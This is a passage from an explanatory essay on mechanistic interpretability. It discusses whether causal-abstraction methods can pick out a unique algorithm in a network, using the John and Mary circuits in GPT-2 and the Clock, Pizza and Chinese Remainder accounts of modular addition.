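Geiger and colleagues connect this theorem to an older problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if implementing a program required only some mapping from physical states to the program's states, almost anything would implement almost any program. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and someone could label them as the steps of a calculation. David Chalmers and others replied that the labelled parts must also have the right causes and effects, including in situations that never arise. Causal abstraction builds in that requirement, but the theorem shows that the requirement doesn't solve the problem when people may label the parts however they like.

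The fifth condition excludes untrained networks from the theorem, but Sutter and colleagues got a similar result with them in experiments. They used the John and Mary task, in which a model has to name the person receiving the drink. Their candidate algorithm has one internal variable, recording whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With a flexible non-linear map, Pythia language models with random weights matched the algorithm's predictions almost perfectly. An untrained version of a network for comparing pairs scored over 80%. A model with random weights has not learned to find the recipient, so a high score on this test can't be evidence that it runs an algorithm for finding the recipient.

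Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassured that such maps are hard to find. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks, the kind of flexible map used in these experiments. This seems to be true of only one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its scores stayed around 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. For two other algorithms on the same task, the same kind of map scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the difficulty of learning such maps offers little reassurance.

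### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training two networks to compute the same function with different algorithms. P, Q and R are each true when a certain pair of inputs matches. One network was trained to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and the other "Q and (P or R)", which always gives the same answer but has different intermediate values. From the second layer on, linear maps scored almost perfectly for the algorithm each network had learned, but only about 75% and 65% for the other one. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms.

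This is good evidence that the restriction can work, although the training had placed each variable in its own set of units, which makes the variables easy for a linear map to find. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, using the size of a vector to mark each symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, but a researcher who uses only linear maps is unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the John and Mary task, where their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training. They admit that they can't formally justify this preference.

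Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementation and set a stricter standard for explanations. They imagine a second machine for comparing pairs, which compares the first pair and then computes the answer from all four inputs at once, without comparing the second pair separately. An alignment map can still recover the missing result, because the second pair matches exactly when the first comparison gives "same" and the final answer is "yes", or the first gives "different" and the final answer is "no". By their definition, this machine implements the three-comparison algorithm. They grant that many people will feel it doesn't, and they trace that feeling to the view that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new circumstances. For example, a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces and does compare each pair should also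 manage it with arrows pointing up and down.

A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this demand. In their main experiment on the John and Mary task, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When they tested the maps on names absent from the maps' training data, the non-linear map for the untrained model failed, while the one for the trained model still scored perfectly. So test inputs have to be new in some respect that the algorithm treats as irrelevant. Even then, correct answers can't distinguish two algorithms that are right about every input, like the two for XOR. To distinguish those, the researcher needs interventions or mistakes on which the algorithms' predictions differ.

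Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Perhaps several explanations of a network are acceptable if each lets people predict and control it. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to change a network's output from "no" to "yes", but less satisfying for someone who wants to know how the network will behave after further training, since two algorithms that produce the same outputs now might change in different ways. It also leaves unanswered the original question of which algorithm the network runs.

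Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for those who want a single explanation, such as requiring researchers to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any component out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one. They also point to Vilas and colleagues' framework, in which an explanation needs support from several kinds of test at several levels. More tests will help choose between rival explanations, such as the two XOR algorithms, only if some of those explanations would fail them.

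### Two circuits for John and Mary

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2, a real language model, though small by current standards. After finding one circuit for the John and Mary task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges, the connections between components. Each circuit was 100% accurate when they switched off every edge outside it. The first had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. They shared 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two. Across twenty such searches, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit.

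Researchers already knew that GPT-2 has backup heads, which take over when someone disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from these backups because they are all active when the model runs normally. Their explanation is that a transformer adds up small contributions from many edges. There are so many possible subsets of edges that some very different ones will have nearly the same total, and the model's choice between two names doesn't depend on the exact total.

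The low overlap makes the circuits look more independent than they are. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still there. Either the shared edges are very important or the rest of the model interferes. The 11 edges common to all twenty circuits also scored over 90% by themselves, and three of them scored 86.7%. When they banned these three edges, Chen and colleagues could no longer find a good circuit for the task.

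They found good circuits without the three edges after splitting the task by the order of the names, and they conclude that no component is indispensable. But in one half the right answer is always the first person mentioned, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit could succeed on either half by copying the name from a fixed position, without working out who gave the drink to whom. The experiments are strong evidence that GPT-2 has no unique circuit for this task, but weaker evidence against a small core shared by all its circuits.

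Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits as meaningful, since each one affects the model's behaviour, and object only to calling any of them *the* mechanism. They compare the circuits' edges, which show where the computation happens. Two circuits with few edges in common could still carry out the same steps, just as two tills with different gears can both add in decimal. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. To find out whether GPT-2 has several algorithms for naming the recipient or one algorithm in several places, someone would have to work out the steps in each circuit and compare them.

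## Modular addition: one algorithm or several

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face uses the modulus 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because 14 leaves a remainder of 2. The task suits a dispute about levels because nobody disagrees about the computational level. The function has an exact definition, and a network learns it because its training rewards only correct sums. The open questions are about the algorithmic and implementational levels.

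Researchers have proposed two algorithms to explain how neural networks do modular addition. Neel Nanda and colleagues described the first, now called Clock, in a small transformer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, proposed the second, Pizza, for networks that didn't seem to fit Clock. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. With modulus 12, each number is 30 degrees further round than the last, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270.

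### Adding 5 and 9 on a clock face

Clock adds the angles. Adding 150 degrees and 270 degrees gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2.

A network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, so it has to add angles indirectly:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

Here 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5) and 9 is at (0, −1). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. They multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which attention can do.

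Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 5 and 9 is (−0.43, −0.25), at 210 degrees. The midpoint for 0 + 2 is at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The points closest to a given line form two opposite wedges of the circle, like slices of pizza.

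The network uses absolute values to treat both ends of a line alike. For a midpoint $(x, y)$, it can compute $|x| - |y|$, then do the same with axes turned by 45 degrees. Neither result changes if $x$ and $y$ both switch sign. For 5 + 9, the results are 0.18 and 0.35, the coordinates of a point at about 63 degrees. The nearest number is 2, at 60 degrees. The angle is slightly off because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ only approximates $\cos 2t$. Units that replace negative sums with 0 can easily compute absolute values, since $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$.

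All four sums below have the answer 2:

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: angle of midpoint | Pizza: distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 60° (after a full turn) | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 60° (after a full turn) | none | 0 |

In the last row, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, although their sum is 0. Pizza therefore can't determine either sum from this circle.

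Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different frequencies, where the frequency is the number of times the numbers go round the circle. This helps only partly with modulus 12. At frequency 2 the numbers 10 and 4 share a point, but so do the answers 2 and 8. A prime modulus such as 59 works better, because no two numbers are exactly opposite and every circle has a separate place for each answer. Two numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite at frequency 3, where their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. At frequency 17 their midpoint is 0.93 from the centre, so that circle can supply the answer.

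### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had normal attention. In another, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, which makes averaging easy and multiplication hard. Both networks learned the task perfectly.

The two algorithms give the same answers but different scores. A network scores every candidate answer $c$ and outputs the one with the highest score. For a circle of frequency $k$, with $w = 2\pi k/59$, the scores are

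$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: } |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. So Pizza's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, while Clock's doesn't. This difference makes Pizza and Clock easier to tell apart than the two XOR algorithms, which could pass all the same tests.

Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure called distance irrelevance. It is the average spread of the right answers' scores among pairs whose two inputs differ by the same amount, divided by the spread over all pairs. The network with normal attention scored 0.85 and the one with fixed attention scored 0.17, as expected if the first ran Clock and the second Pizza. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how slightly changing each input's representation affects a score. The effects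 should match in Pizza, which adds the two representations, but they generally differ in Clock. The similarity was 33% with normal attention and 99% with fixed attention.

They also compared the formulas with the fixed-attention network's scores, restricted to one circle at a time. Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance and Clock's about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated from the other, so Clock's 75% does not indicate that the network was partly running Clock.

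Zhong and colleagues then varied attention gradually between fixed and normal. Networks shifted fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks shifted only when attention was closer to normal. One very wide network looked like Pizza even with fully normal attention. Some networks fell between the two, and Zhong and colleagues suggested that these might use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

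### One algorithm for every network

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A network could add modulo 91 by finding the two cosets that contain the sum and taking the number they have in common.

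This can't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate cosets instead. Their example comes from Zhong and colleagues' own Pizza network, in which one group of units has frequency 15. The response of these units rises and falls once every 59/15, or about 3.93, input numbers. A unit whose response peaks at 20 therefore responds almost as strongly at 16 and 24, but is silent at 22, about half a cycle away. The numbers within a few steps of 4 from 20 form an approximate coset.

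The network adds the scores from each group of units. If the correct sum is 20, the frequency-15 group also gives high scores to 16 and 24. A frequency-17 group, with steps of 7, gives high scores to 13, 20 and 27, so only 20 gets high scores from both groups. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to stand out grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number their networks learned grew at about that rate.

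The experiments covered transformers with normal attention, transformers with fixed attention, and networks with no attention. The networks had one to four layers, and the moduli ranged from 3 to 4,999. The main test replaced the input to each unit with a fitted combination of waves. Across a wide range of training settings, with ten random seeds for each, the networks usually kept perfect accuracy. One wave for each input number was enough in the first layer, but later layers of transformers also needed waves that depend on the sum $a+b$.

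In 2023, only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers showed clean circles, while the rest showed lines or more complicated curves. Using the same approach, McCracken and colleagues found that such curves appear when a plot has one frequency on one axis and a different frequency on the other.

These results are good evidence that the units compute with waves, but weaker evidence for the Chinese Remainder account, because any unit with a wave-shaped response is active on an approximate coset, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. Their evidence from exact cosets is mixed. With modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, but with modulus 91, networks showed no such preference across 100,000 training runs. McCracken and colleagues count both results as support for the theory, and the first as strong support.

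### Looking for Clock in trained networks

McCracken and colleagues accepted that Clock and Pizza circuits could be very different in detail. Later in 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues denied in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that trained networks contain Clock circuits at all. They grouped first-layer units by frequency and plotted their combined inputs for every pair of numbers. A Clock circuit should place these points on the edge of a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at one point, while a Pizza circuit should fill the inside. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock network and found that its points filled the inside in almost the same pattern as the Pizza network's. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with normal attention differed little from those with fixed attention.

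Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that Clock can't occur if every first-layer unit simply adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, with matching distributions of phases. But this assumption excludes the multiplication that defines Clock, so the evidence against Clock comes from their measurements. In these, some first-layer units in networks with normal attention also respond to the sum $a+b$, as Clock units would. Individual networks of the two types overlap on both of the 2023 measures, but their distributions differ strongly on gradient symmetricity. The evidence against a pure Clock is strong, but the claim that both types "implement the same algorithm" requires treating the remaining differences as unimportant.

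Researchers still use the 2023 distinction between Clock and Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for its networks, far above the 0.6 cutoff for Pizza. These values are evidence against Pizza but don't establish Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similarly high values in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, whose first layers keep separate coordinates for each number instead of adding the angles.

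Other researchers describe the computation differently. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls it majority voting among frequencies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that, in networks without attention, the input weights form nearly square waves and each unit's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. A network could fit both of these descriptions and the Chinese Remainder account.

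### How different two algorithms must be

Whether networks multiply coordinates is a question of fact, but whether Clock and Pizza would count as two algorithms depends partly on how much detail belongs in an algorithm. At a coarse level, both place the numbers on circles, combine them on each circle, and add up the scores, so they are two implementations of one algorithm. At a finer level, they are two algorithms, because Clock multiplies coordinates while Pizza averages them and takes absolute values. At a still finer level, Pizza with frequencies 3, 15 and 17 differs from Pizza with any other set of frequencies.

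McCracken and colleagues choose the coarse description. They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores connected points one layer of neighbours at a time and which programmers can write with different data structures. They also place it on Marr's computational level. But all these networks compute the same function by design, and the abstract algorithm describes how they combine frequencies to compute it, so it belongs on the algorithmic level.

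Marr's levels don't determine how detailed the description of an algorithm should be. Suppose two cash registers both add decimal digits from the right and carry, but one looks up 7 + 5 in a stored table and the other counts up five from 7. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on whether adding two digits counts as a single step.

The choice of description can depend on what someone wants to predict. The coarse description is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs, but it doesn't predict what happens when researchers remove all but one circle. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network got 91.4% of sums right with three circles but only 32.8% with one. With one circle, it failed at particular differences between the inputs, as Pizza's formula predicts.

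### Comparing sets of implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. They allow for approximate equivalence by measuring how far apart the two sets of implementations are.

Sun and Toneva's criterion gives different answers for Clock and Pizza depending on how the two algorithms are described. If Clock is described as multiplying and Pizza as averaging, a network that multiplies implements only Clock, so the two are not equivalent. If both are described only as combining approximate cosets, they have the same implementations and are equivalent. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and argue that defining equivalence without such a choice has absurd consequences.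 Researchers therefore can't use the criterion to choose a description.

They also offer a test that compares two networks without first interpreting either. Researchers make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the task, then check whether each network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is near 1 if they can't tell the difference and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

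Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups, so the test can show that two algorithms are partly alike.

Their experiments do not include modular addition, where the test could compare networks with normal and fixed attention. A high score would suggest that the networks work alike without showing how. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the test measures how well a linear map can turn one network's representations into the other's. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated across the full set of inputs, so two Pizza networks that had learned different frequencies would probably get a low score. To count them as running the same algorithm, researchers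 would have to decide in advance that the choice of frequencies doesn't matter, and include variants that use different frequencies.
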